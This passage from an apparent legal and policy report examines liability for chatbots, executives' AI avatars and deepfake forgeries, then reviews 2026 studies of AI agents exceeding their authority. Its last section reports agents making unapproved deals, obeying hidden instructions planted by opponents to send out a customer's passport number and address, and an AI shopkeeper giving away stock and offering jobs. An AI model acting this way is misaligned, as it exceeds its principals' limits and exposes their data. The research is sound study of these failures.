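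The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then had it reprogrammed to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist) and added a filter to keep that word out of its replies. But the company would not sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the false claims reappeared, so the association sued.

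Aesthetify told the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that its chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and no human had decided what it would say. An outside developer had trained the chatbot only on the company's material, which contained no false claims about the two doctors' qualifications.

On 12 May 2026 the court ruled for the association. The judges held that a business can act through software, relying on a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a website that assembled contracts automatically. They accepted that nobody could trace a particular answer to a human decision, but they treated the chatbot's answers as the business's own acts because people had chosen to put it on the website and decided how to configure it. The same reasoning supports treating the replies of a ministry's chatbot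 as acts of the state.

The judges also thought that the quick repair proved how much control Aesthetify had. This is less convincing, because a company that can block one word after a complaint cannot necessarily predict the next false answer. But the main ruling does not depend on whether the company could predict its false answers, because the court treated them as the company's own breach, and an order to stop a breach does not require fault.

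Aesthetify wanted the court to apply the more lenient rules for businesses such as online marketplaces, which are liable for other people's breaches only if they neglect reasonable precautions. The court refused because the chatbot was not another person. It added that Aesthetify would have lost under those rules too, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications and the company could easily have installed its filter before the launch. The court left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions, which nobody had done here.

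The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court held the two doctors liable, but the order is against their company. DLA Piper also suggests that this ruling and *Moffatt* may point to a trend towards holding companies in effect strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. Strict liability describes the German case better than the Canadian one, because Rivers still required a lack of care, though he found it on thin evidence.

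### Why the association did not need a victim

German unfair-competition law prohibits misleading commercial conduct that could lead consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The association did not have to find a patient who had booked because of the false titles, let alone one whose treatment had gone badly. It sought an order to protect future customers, who had not lost anything yet. German law lets registered consumer associations bring such cases themselves, which is sensible because a person who spots a false answer and goes to another clinic has no reason to sue.

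Aesthetify argued that its chatbot's answers could not have influenced anyone, because people know that AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges replied that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to distrust. They cited no research on what consumers believe, so a company with good survey evidence might persuade another court.

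Repairing the chatbot did not end the case either. German courts presume that a business that has broken the rule once may break it again, and normally only a promise not to repeat the violation, backed by a penalty, removes that presumption. Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaches the order through its own fault. Otherwise, it had to pay only €260 plus interest for the warning letter, and the costs of the case. A patient who had paid for a treatment because of the false titles would have to bring a separate claim and prove a loss.

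### Laws that stop a firm from blaming the AI

California and Utah have passed laws against the kind of excuse that Air Canada and Aesthetify tried. California's law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, had much graver harms in mind than a wrong fare. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

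The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition on arguing that the AI acted by itself "narrow but targeted". Defendants keep every other defence, and may offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Suppose a kitchen shop's chatbot tells a customer that a glass dish is safe on a gas flame, and the dish shatters and cuts the customer's hand. The shop cannot blame the chatbot's independent action, but it can offer evidence that the customer had put the dish on the stove before reading the answer, or that the chatbot's developer had ignored a report of the same error.

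Foreseeability is harder to separate from the prohibited argument, because if the shop says that nobody could have expected such an answer, it is in effect blaming the AI's unpredictability. A court could reasonably distinguish evidence about the shop from evidence about the technology. If the chatbot had answered thousands of test questions about cookware correctly, that would be relevant to how careful the shop had been. But the general unpredictability of language models should count against a shop that used one without testing it.

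AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill starts from the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care. An injured customer still has to prove that lack of care. If Moffatt had sued in California with AB 316 in force, the law would have removed the airline's separate-entity argument but would not have helped prove that the airline was careless.

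Utah adopted its rule earlier, in Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024). That law took effect in May 2024, and the legislature replaced it a year later. Under the current version, Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company accused of breaking a statute that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI made the unlawful statement. The rule would not reach an ordinary negligence claim like Moffatt's.

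A company in Utah can still argue that the statement was true or that it misled nobody. If a statute applies only when the company knew its statement was false, the rule does not settle whose knowledge counts.

Telling consumers that they are dealing with AI does not excuse false answers either. Utah requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI to a consumer who clearly asks, and the state can fine it up to $2,500 for each violation. If Giacomelli, the BMW owner in Toronto, had been selling his car in Utah, the dealer would not have had to tell him that "Quinn" was a chatbot unless he asked. The state cannot enforce the disclosure rules against a business whose chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of a conversation and throughout it, but the business is still responsible if the chatbot gives a false price.

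### AI doubles that present company results

A false statement to investors can cost far more than one to a customer, because thousands of people may trade on it without ever contacting the company. Several chief executives have nevertheless let AI doubles present their results. In May 2025 the Swedish payments company Klarna published an 83-second video in which a double of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it was an AI avatar and then summarised the quarter (Shibu, *Klarna's CEO Used an AI Clone of Himself to Report Quarterly Earnings*, 2025).

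Eric Yuan of the video-calling company Zoom used a double on an earnings call two days later, according to PYMNTS's *Executives Using AI Avatars Face a Patchwork of Regulations*. Zoom took precautions, according to the script it published. The head of investor relations first gave the usual warning that forecasts may prove wrong, and the double disclosed that it was AI-generated before discussing the business. The chief financial officer, Michelle Chang, then presented the financial results and the outlook. The double still made factual claims that an investor could rely on, such as that the number of customers using Zoom's call-centre product had grown 65% in a year.

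Customers Bancorp, a Pennsylvania bank, was much less open on 24 April 2026. An AI clone of its chief executive, Sam Sidhu, spoke to analysts for nearly half an hour before Sidhu told them it was a clone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026). The chief financial officer told listeners that his own presentation "was me the whole time". Sidhu then took questions himself.

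An investor could complain that the bank had misled its listeners about who was speaking. Analysts sometimes listen for hesitation in an executive's voice, and a synthetic voice may hide it. But a fraud claim would require the deception to matter to a reasonable investor and to cause a loss, and Sidhu revealed the deception during the same call. The bank's shares fell 4% that day and recovered the next trading day. The fall would be hard to attribute to the AI double, because the bank had also reported a loss on an apartment-development loan.

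Sidhu called the presentation the first of its kind on a public company's earnings call, but Zoom had used an AI double on an earnings call eleven months earlier. Few investors would buy or sell the bank's shares because of that mistake, so it is unlikely to support a legal claim.

The doubles at Zoom and Customers Bancorp were scripted avatars that delivered prepared remarks. Executives are also beginning to build interactive doubles. Meta has been developing one of Mark Zuckerberg to talk to employees, according to *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone* (Burleigh, 2026). *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (The Star, 2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, who runs the digital currency company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, writing and internal company communications. Such a double could eventually answer shareholders' questions without anyone approving its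 answers in advance.

### Who makes a statement to investors

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The leading case on who "makes" a statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). An investment adviser had helped write prospectuses for a legally separate group of funds. Shareholders in the adviser's parent company sued, alleging that the prospectuses were misleading.

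The Court decided by five votes to four that the adviser had not made the statements. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* (2011) explains that the maker is the one with "ultimate authority over the statement", including its content and whether to communicate it. A Bloomberg BNA summary (2014) compares the maker to a speaker and the adviser to a speechwriter. The law firm Cooley notes that the Court also treated attributing a statement to someone as strong evidence that only that person made it.

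The test is easy to apply to a scripted avatar. If a chief executive approves the remarks and the company broadcasts them, the company has made the statement, and the executive probably has too. The supplier of the synthetic voice has not made it, because it had no say in whether to publish the words.

A company should count as the maker of its interactive double's answers even if it chooses not to review them. This case is more difficult because the company could argue that nobody had authority over a sentence that nobody had seen. But a company can have authority without using it. In *Janus*, the adviser escaped liability because the fund had the final say over the adviser's drafts. A company also has the final say over its double's answers, since it can require a human to review them or keep the double away from investors altogether.

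It is less certain that the chief executive personally makes the double's statements. The use of the executive's name and face would be strong evidence of this, but the executive could answer that the investor relations department ran the double and controlled what it published.

A supplier that did not make a false statement may still be liable for spreading it. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a person who knowingly spreads someone else's false statement to deceive investors can break other parts of the same rule. That holding might apply to a supplier that kept distributing a double's answers in order to mislead investors.

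### Proving that the firm knew the words were false

Moffatt only had to show carelessness, but an investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove *scienter*, which means an intention to deceive or, in most American courts, recklessness. Even if a state law like AB 316 applied, the investor would still have to prove scienter, because the law only takes away a defence.

In recent "AI washing" cases, investors allege that companies exaggerated their use of AI. According to WilmerHale's *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* (2026), these claims go ahead only if investors identify specific, verifiable statements about present conditions, along with internal facts from the time that contradict them. Sidhu's double called AI the biggest opportunity in a generation for a bank like Customers, which is too vague to disprove. It also said that the bank's 500 AI agents and queries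 were doing the work of 15 employees. An investor could check that claim against the bank's records, though there is no sign that it was false.

Suppose an interactive double tells shareholders that its company has signed a $40 million contract, when the two sides are still negotiating. If the finance director reads the answer, knows it is false and leaves it online, the investors have a strong case, and it makes little difference that software wrote it.

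If no one at the company reads the AI's answer, the investors will probably have to argue that the company was reckless. *Can AI Act With Scienter?* suggests that the question may be whether it is reckless to use AI to draft disclosure documents. It quotes a court's definition of recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that presents a known or obvious danger of misleading investors. Under that definition, it would rarely be reckless to use AI for a first draft that accountants and lawyers then check, but it might be reckless to let an AI double discuss contracts with shareholders a month after it had invented a contract.

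Different parts of the company may also each know only part of the truth. The sales director might know that the contract is unsigned but not that the double has mentioned it, while the investor relations team has read the double's answer and believes it. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a 1987 ruling on corporate crime, under which a company's knowledge can be the sum of what its different parts know. American courts disagree about how far this reasoning extends to securities fraud. Combining this knowledge can fairly show that the company had the information, but it doesn't show an intention to deceive when neither the sales director nor the investor relations team meant to mislead anyone.

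*Operational Agency* also argues that developers cannot plead ignorance of risks identified in their systems' logs. If the double's log recorded "contract not signed" just before it announced the contract, the investors' lawyers would certainly use the entry. On its own, the entry would prove only that the system had retrieved the right information. A series of such entries would be more damaging if staff had received and ignored them, because that could amount to recklessness.

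*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes a broader idea of corporate knowledge, based on how efficiently a company can find information and how reliable its methods are. On this approach, a company whose AI could find the unsigned contract in a second might count as knowing that it was unsigned. Such easy access is a good reason to say the company should have checked, but failing to check is usually negligence rather than fraud. Treating it as fraud would make companies with well-organised records easier to sue than companies with chaotic ones.

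Forecasts are even harder to challenge. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who sue over a company's forecast may have to prove that an executive officer made or approved it while actually knowing it was false. If the double improvised a revenue forecast, there might be no such officer. The company would then be better off because nobody had considered the words, as the Australian tax office was in its dispute with Pintarich. The investors could argue that the officers approved all the double's answers by putting it online, but that would not prove that any of them knew this forecast was false. The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, could still act.

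Under English criminal law, a company could traditionally be convicted of fraud only if a person who was its "directing mind and will" was guilty. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) points out that prosecutors may find no such person if an AI system generates misleading environmental claims by itself. In 2023 Parliament widened the test to include crimes by senior managers, which makes large companies easier to prosecute, but a manager must still have committed the crime.

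## Forged and hijacked official statements

A firm or government can also face a claim over words it had no part in producing. A criminal might clone a chief executive's voice, or break into an official website and post a false announcement. AI also gives officials a new excuse, because a minister who regrets a real statement can say somebody faked it.

Recipients often can't tell a forgery from a real statement by looking at it, so they have to check something else. The most useful check depends on whether the message appeared on an official channel.

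### Forgeries on outside channels

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers changed the news ticker during a broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24. The new text, presented as a message from President Volodymyr Zelensky, told Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. The same day, a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated or altered recording) showed Zelensky saying much the same. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel reported that hackers had put the video on Ukrainian websites. Judging by the file's metadata, the channel's own copy was created only two hours before the channel posted it.

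Zelensky quickly filmed a reply calling the messages a childish provocation, and Ukrainians mocked the fake's poor picture and sound. The surrender call was not an act of Ukraine, because no Ukrainian official had made or published it. Soldiers who saw it could check with a commanding officer, since a real order to surrender would come down the chain of command. Any who gave up their weapons without checking might be captured, and would be unlikely to win a claim against Ukraine.

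Similar fakes have continued to appear. In August 2026, deepfakes showed two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Even genuine videos would not have bound Ukraine, because individual lawmakers have no power to surrender for their country.

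An impostor who posed as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in 2025 used private messages, which fact-checkers cannot see. In mid-June the impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to the State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Fortune (2025) reports that the department warned all US embassies and consulates.

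The display name looked like a government e-mail address, but Signal lets users choose their own. In the railcar case, even a real address on Recovery Express's domain did not give Arillotta apparent authority, so a name that the State Department never issued should be much weaker evidence of authority. A foreign minister could have checked by calling the US embassy on a number already on file.

The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* states that the cable reported no direct cyber threat to the department but warned that outsiders might expose information shared with them. A minister who confided in the impostor would therefore have harmed their own government first, and perhaps also the United States if the secret was American.

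Ordinary people can lose money in the same way. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) describes Facebook and Instagram ads in which deepfakes of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promoted nonexistent welfare schemes. Victims lost money through UPI, India's instant payment system. They could have looked for the scheme on a government website before paying. Unless the police or a bank recovers the money, they bear the loss, because the government promised them nothing.

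### False statements on a hacked official channel

At 12:13 a.m. on 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state-run news agency, the Qatar News Agency, published false quotations from a speech that the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, had supposedly given at a military ceremony the previous day. Checking the official website would therefore not have exposed them as false. The agency's Twitter feed carried them too. They expressed support for Iran, Israel, Hezbollah and Hamas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* (2017).

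Hackers had been inside the agency's network since 19 April. According to *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'*, their malware apparently collected every employee's log-in details, which let them publish stories just as the agency's journalists did.

A government that doubted the quotations could still check them against other evidence. Qatar announced almost immediately that hackers had broken in, and many witnesses confirmed that the emir had attended the ceremony but given no speech. But Saudi and Emirati media insisted that the report was true. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar. In *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), Qatar's Government Communications Office calls the fake comments a pretext. If that is right, better authentication would not have changed the four governments' minds,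 though it might have made others less likely to believe their story.

The remarks were not legally Qatar's, because an intruder using an official's password is not an official, but Qatar bore most of the loss. The Washington Post, citing unnamed US intelligence officials, reported that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan the day before the hack. The UAE denies involvement. If its officials ordered the hack, the false post was an act of the UAE, and Qatar could bring a claim against it.

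Outsiders can also place material on official social media pages without hacking them. Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second ‘Spamouflage’ campaign* (2025) describes bots, which it links to China, that placed deepfakes on the public accounts of Canadian government departments. The campaign posted 100 to 200 deepfakes a day. If one appears as a reply under a department's announcement, a hurried reader may not notice that the department didn't publish it.

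### Forgers, apparent authority and weak security

Apparent authority depends on the principal's own conduct, so a forger who creates the whole appearance of authority without the principal's help cannot bind anyone, however convincing the fake is.

The result changes if the principal's own conduct misled the victim. Suppose a bank hires a contractor to run its AI spokesperson on a messaging app, then dismisses the contractor but leaves the account listed on its contact page. If the contractor uses the account to offer customers a special savings rate, those customers can argue that they believed the offer because the bank's page listed the account.

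Weak security alone doesn't normally create apparent authority. A company that protects its website with an obvious password is careless, but it hasn't told anyone that a person who guesses the password may speak for it.

Carelessness could still support estoppel, because the Restatement's rule also covers a person who "carelessly" causes a false belief that someone is acting for them. A victim would have a fair argument if the company had ignored repeated warnings about the password, and a much stronger one if the company knew about the false announcement and left it online, like the furniture dealer who let a stranger take customers' deposits.

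Two businesses can agree in advance who bears the risk of a forged message. Under Article 13 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996), a recipient who properly follows a checking procedure that the sender has agreed to may treat a message as the sender's, even if an impostor sent it. This protection ends once the sender has warned the recipient and the recipient has had reasonable time to react. The rule encourages senders to choose a good procedure and recipients to follow it.

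Under international law, a hacker's words don't seem to become the state's, but the state may be responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions if it owed another state a duty to take them. The League of Nations' jurists took much the same approach to the murders on Greek soil. Staying silent after the false statement is more dangerous for the state than poor security, because silence can support a claim in estoppel, as it can after a double's mistaken promise.

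### Genuine statements that the principal calls fake

In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla would not confirm that recordings of Elon Musk praising its Autopilot driver-assistance system were genuine, and its lawyers suggested that some might be deepfakes. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this position "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath about which statements were authentic (Fortune, 2023). The order was sensible because the person who supposedly made a statement usually knows best whether it is real, and a false answer under oath can lead to prosecution.

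The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend". As people learn how easy it is to fake a recording, they become more likely to doubt real ones. Michigan Public (2023) reported that courts had not yet accepted the excuse.

Voters may be easier to persuade, at least when the evidence is written. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found across several studies that politicians could gain support by falsely calling real scandals fake. This claim was less believable when the evidence was video than when it was text. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describe the results for audio and video as inconclusive. Politicians who merely cast doubt on such evidence did no better than those who did not respond, but accusing opponents of a smear showed some signs of working.

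People can't always tell an honest denial from a dishonest one. Some commenters in Russia guessed that Zelensky had posted the surrender video himself in desperation and then changed his mind. A denial is more credible when it gives people something to check. In July 2026 India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said someone had used AI to alter footage of his remarks to reporters outside Parliament. He filed a police complaint and published its number, according to Prokerala's *Piyush Goyal files police complaint over AI-generated deepfake video*. People could also compare the clip with reporters' recordings of the remarks.

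When a principal denies a genuine statement, a person who relied on it bears the loss unless they can prove it was genuine. If they prove it, a promise that was binding when the minister made it remains binding despite the denial. Proof is hardest for a private conversation with an interactive double, because there are no witnesses, the user's screenshot is easy to fake, and the principal holds the only other record.

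### What a link to the official text proves

The simplest way to authenticate a statement is to link to the official text, as the QR code on Victoria Shi's videos does. If the link leads to the ministry's real website and the wording matches, someone with access to that website published those words. This check exposes most forgeries posted on other channels.

However, a forger can copy a whole website. In July 2017 Reuters circulated a false story that six Arab countries had asked FIFA, football's governing body, to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar. The story came from a copy of the Swiss news site The Local hosted at a newly registered address. A QR code could lead to a similar copy of a ministry's website.

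A link to the official website also fails to verify a statement when hackers control the site. If the remarks falsely attributed to Qatar's emir had come in a video with a QR code, the code could have led to the same remarks on the news agency's own page.

### What a cryptographic signature proves

A cryptographic signature ties a particular text to a secret key, so it doesn't depend on where the text appears. A ministry would use one as follows:

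1. It creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. Its software reduces the statement to a short string of characters, called a hash, and uses the secret key to produce a signature from it.
3. The recipient's software uses the public key to check that the signature fits the text.

If someone changes "no further tests this year" to "no further tests", the hash changes and the check fails. The recipient also needs to know that the public key belongs to the ministry, because a forger can create a key pair and label it "Foreign Ministry". Two governments could exchange public keys through their embassies, but members of the public usually have to rely on a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who owns a key and vouches for it.

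A valid digital signature proves only that someone or something with access to the secret key signed that exact text. If a ministry's interactive double signs every reply automatically, the signature is good evidence that the reply came from the ministry's system, which helps with attribution. But it doesn't show that any official approved the words or intended to make a promise. Establishing what the signer had the power to promise requires separate proof of the signer's mandate.

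A signature also does not prove that a statement is true. In January 2026, the Trump administration shared a realistic but edited image of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*). If the White House had signed the image, the signature would still have been valid.

How well signing works against hackers depends on where the principal keeps the key. If Qatar's news agency had signed every article automatically, the hackers' article would have had a valid signature too. If an editor had to approve each signature on a separate device, the hackers could have published the article but not signed it. The missing signature would then have given readers reason to be suspicious, if the agency normally signed everything.

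Signatures also make false denials harder. A minister who disowns a signed statement has to claim that someone stole or misused the key, and people will ask why the ministry did not report this earlier. But a signature remains valid when someone reposts an old statement as if it were new, so the signed text should include a date.

### What content credentials prove

Content credentials extend signing to pictures, video and sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the standard. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, which can show what device or software made it, how it was edited and whether AI generated it. The record includes a hash of the content, so a viewer's software can detect later changes. When someone edits the file in compatible software, the program adds a new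 record that refers to the earlier one.

Valid credentials prove which key signed the record and that nobody has since changed the record or the content it covers. They don't prove that the record is accurate or that the events in a video happened. If someone pointed a C2PA camera at a screen showing a deepfake, the credentials would correctly show that the camera had recorded the footage.

Missing credentials prove very little, because many websites strip them from uploaded files and screen recordings don't preserve them. The standard lets publishers add an invisible watermark that helps software find a stored copy of the credentials, but this works only if the watermark survives and the viewer's software checks for it.

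For a ministry's scripted avatar, credentials could show that AI generated the picture and that the ministry published the video. They would show who approved the script only if the ministry added that information, and viewers would have to trust that it was accurate.

### The labels that Article 50 requires

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2026, require some of this information. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not postpone the transparency rules. Providers of generative systems already on the market before August had longer to add machine-readable marks, but their deadline passed on 2 December 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

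Article 50 has three main consequences for AI representatives:

- The provider of a chatbot or interactive double must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- The provider of a system that generates text, sound or images must mark its output so that software can detect its artificial origin.
- An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose this to viewers. It must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

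A public authority that builds and uses its own system can have all of these duties. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees as a deepfake, even if the company does not intend to deceive anyone. A realistic avatar of an invented person can also count, so a government could not avoid the label by making up a spokesperson. Viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so a hidden watermark is not enough.

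The exception for human review covers only text. An agency can publish an AI-written storm warning without a label if an official checks it and the agency takes responsibility for it. If a realistic avatar reads the same warning in a video, the video needs a label, even though an official approved every word.

Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. Fines will do little to deter criminals or hostile intelligence services. The required label also shows only that AI made the content, so an official avatar and a forgery of it could carry the same label.

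### Official avatars and more believable forgeries

When a government uses an AI-generated spokesperson, it makes forgeries harder to recognise. Ukrainians ridiculed the deepfake of Zelensky partly because it looked and sounded wrong, but an official avatar may look slightly wrong even when it is genuine. A forger can also copy the avatar from the government's own videos.

Witnesses are also less useful when the official representative is an avatar. People at the military ceremony could say that Qatar's emir had given no speech there, but nobody can be physically present with an avatar to confirm that it did not speak.

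Supporters of official avatars can reply that signed channels offset this risk, and may even make an avatar safer than a minister. A minister talks to reporters in corridors and appears in other people's recordings, so the ministry can't sign everything the minister says. An avatar speaks only in videos the ministry generates, so the ministry can sign every one and tell the public to ignore any unsigned video of the avatar.

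This reply is convincing for foreign ministries, banks and newsrooms, which can check signatures routinely and have good reason to. It is much weaker for someone who sees a clip on Telegram or an advertisement for a welfare payment, because few people will verify a signature unless their phone does it for them. A ministry might protect more of them with a simpler precaution, such as announcing that its avatar will never ask for money or give military orders, which people can remember without any software.

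## How often AI agents exceed their authority, and how to limit it

A signature can prove that a statement came from a firm's AI system, but it doesn't stop the system from promising something the firm never allowed. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving an AI agent written rules, having it deal with a simulated customer or opponent, and comparing its actions with the rules. In tests published in 2026, agents broke rules in between 2% and well over half of conversations, depending on the model and on what the researchers counted.

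### Agents that negotiate for buyers and sellers

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 AI models in 1,435 simulated negotiations each, over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. Each agent could accept some prices by itself, but had to ask its principal about others and refuse the rest. An agent selling a bicycle, for example, might be allowed to accept $300 but have to ask about $270 and refuse $240. Some agents also held documents they could share only with permission. Asking was easy, because the simulated principal always answered and each question used only one of the agent's ten turns.

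Depending on the model, agents made a deal or shared a document without the necessary permission in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Liu separately counts deals beyond the principal's absolute limit as breaches of loyalty, and these occurred in 1% to 26% of negotiations. A court would probably treat an unapproved deal of either kind as exceeding actual authority. In about a third of the situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the deals that agents made afterwards met the old limit but not the new one.

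Some opponents hid instructions to the agent in their messages. In one message, disguised as an automated compliance check, the opponent asked for the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent sent both. Agents followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. False deadlines and invented legal limits had almost no effect on how often agents breached their duties. An opponent would have trouble enforcing a deal obtained through hidden instructions, because someone who has manipulated an agent can't reasonably believe that the principal agreed.

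These rates probably don't apply directly to the best commercial models. Liu tested only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and switched off or limited their step-by-step reasoning. But the agents had enough information to follow the rules. A simple program that Liu wrote, with some inside knowledge of the tests, never exceeded its authority and represented its principal correctly in 92% of negotiations. The best AI model did so in 75%.

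Making an agent more cautious can also make it less useful. When Liu gave one model instructions from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), another test of loyalty, the model breached its duties less often, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* includes harmless requests that the agent should carry out, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

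Agents also traded real goods in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). With $100 each to spend, they bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. This was wasteful but probably authorised, since the owner had let the agent choose what to buy.

In parallel trials, agents running on a weaker model sold the same items for less and paid more for them, yet the employees they represented rated the deals just as fair. A firm therefore can't assume from a lack of complaints that its agents are performing well.

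Some bad deals happen because the agent doesn't know enough about what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each talked to an AI model for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded a book for them. The agent and the employee preferred the same book in a pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. An agent that relies on such a short chat can easily misjudge what its principal has implicitly authorised.

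### Agents that serve customers

The best-known customer-service test, tau-bench, dates from 2024. An AI model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent under test answers questions and changes bookings or orders under a written policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses tau-bench to measure whether agents follow explicit rules, such as those on refunds and change fees. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent in the successor test, tau2-bench, must refuse some requests and carry out others correctly.

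A high score doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline test and explains that the score depends only on the final state of the bookings database and on whether the agent gave the customer certain facts. Policy compliance is graded separately, and that grade doesn't affect the score. An agent that promised a customer a full refund but never entered it in the database could therefore pass, although the airline might have to honour the promise. *J-tau* (2026) adds that some tau-bench tasks are impossible or have no fixed answer, and that the test's method of combining scores overrates some models.

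*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades an AI agent's result and procedure separately. In one task, a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment. If the bank wants written confirmation, US rules require it to tell the customer so and give the address to write to. An agent could file the dispute correctly but forget this step. The researchers ran seven models on 120 such tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated services. The agents reached the right result in 69% of the 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required procedure in only 14%. In banking, the figures were 94% and 6%.

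Most of these failures would not bind a firm to anything. Many were omitted notices, and a run failed if it failed any one check. An AI judge did much of the grading. An expert agreed with it on 88% of 120 runs, but the researchers had used those same runs to refine the judge. The seven models tested did not include the strongest ones now available. Even so, a firm that checks only whether its agent filed the right form will miss most of what the agent did wrong in the process.

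### The AI shopkeeper and its AI manager

Unlike the tests, which use simulated customers, Anthropic's office shop had real ones who enjoyed tricking it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI "CEO" to supervise the AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO refused more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects this was because both AIs ran on the same underlying model and had the same weaknesses.

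The shopkeeper also made or nearly made commitments it had no authority to make. It offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It declared another employee chief executive after a confused vote on the AI chief executive's name. Both AIs were ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price until a human told them that a 1958 law prohibits such contracts. When the system moved to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

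Nobody counted how many conversations went well, so these incidents don't provide an error rate. Newer models are better at business, but that is a separate skill from staying within their authority. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranks models by how much money they have after running a simulated vending business for a year. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500, but the score doesn't measure whether a model kept to its owner's limits.

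### Why a known error rate matters in court

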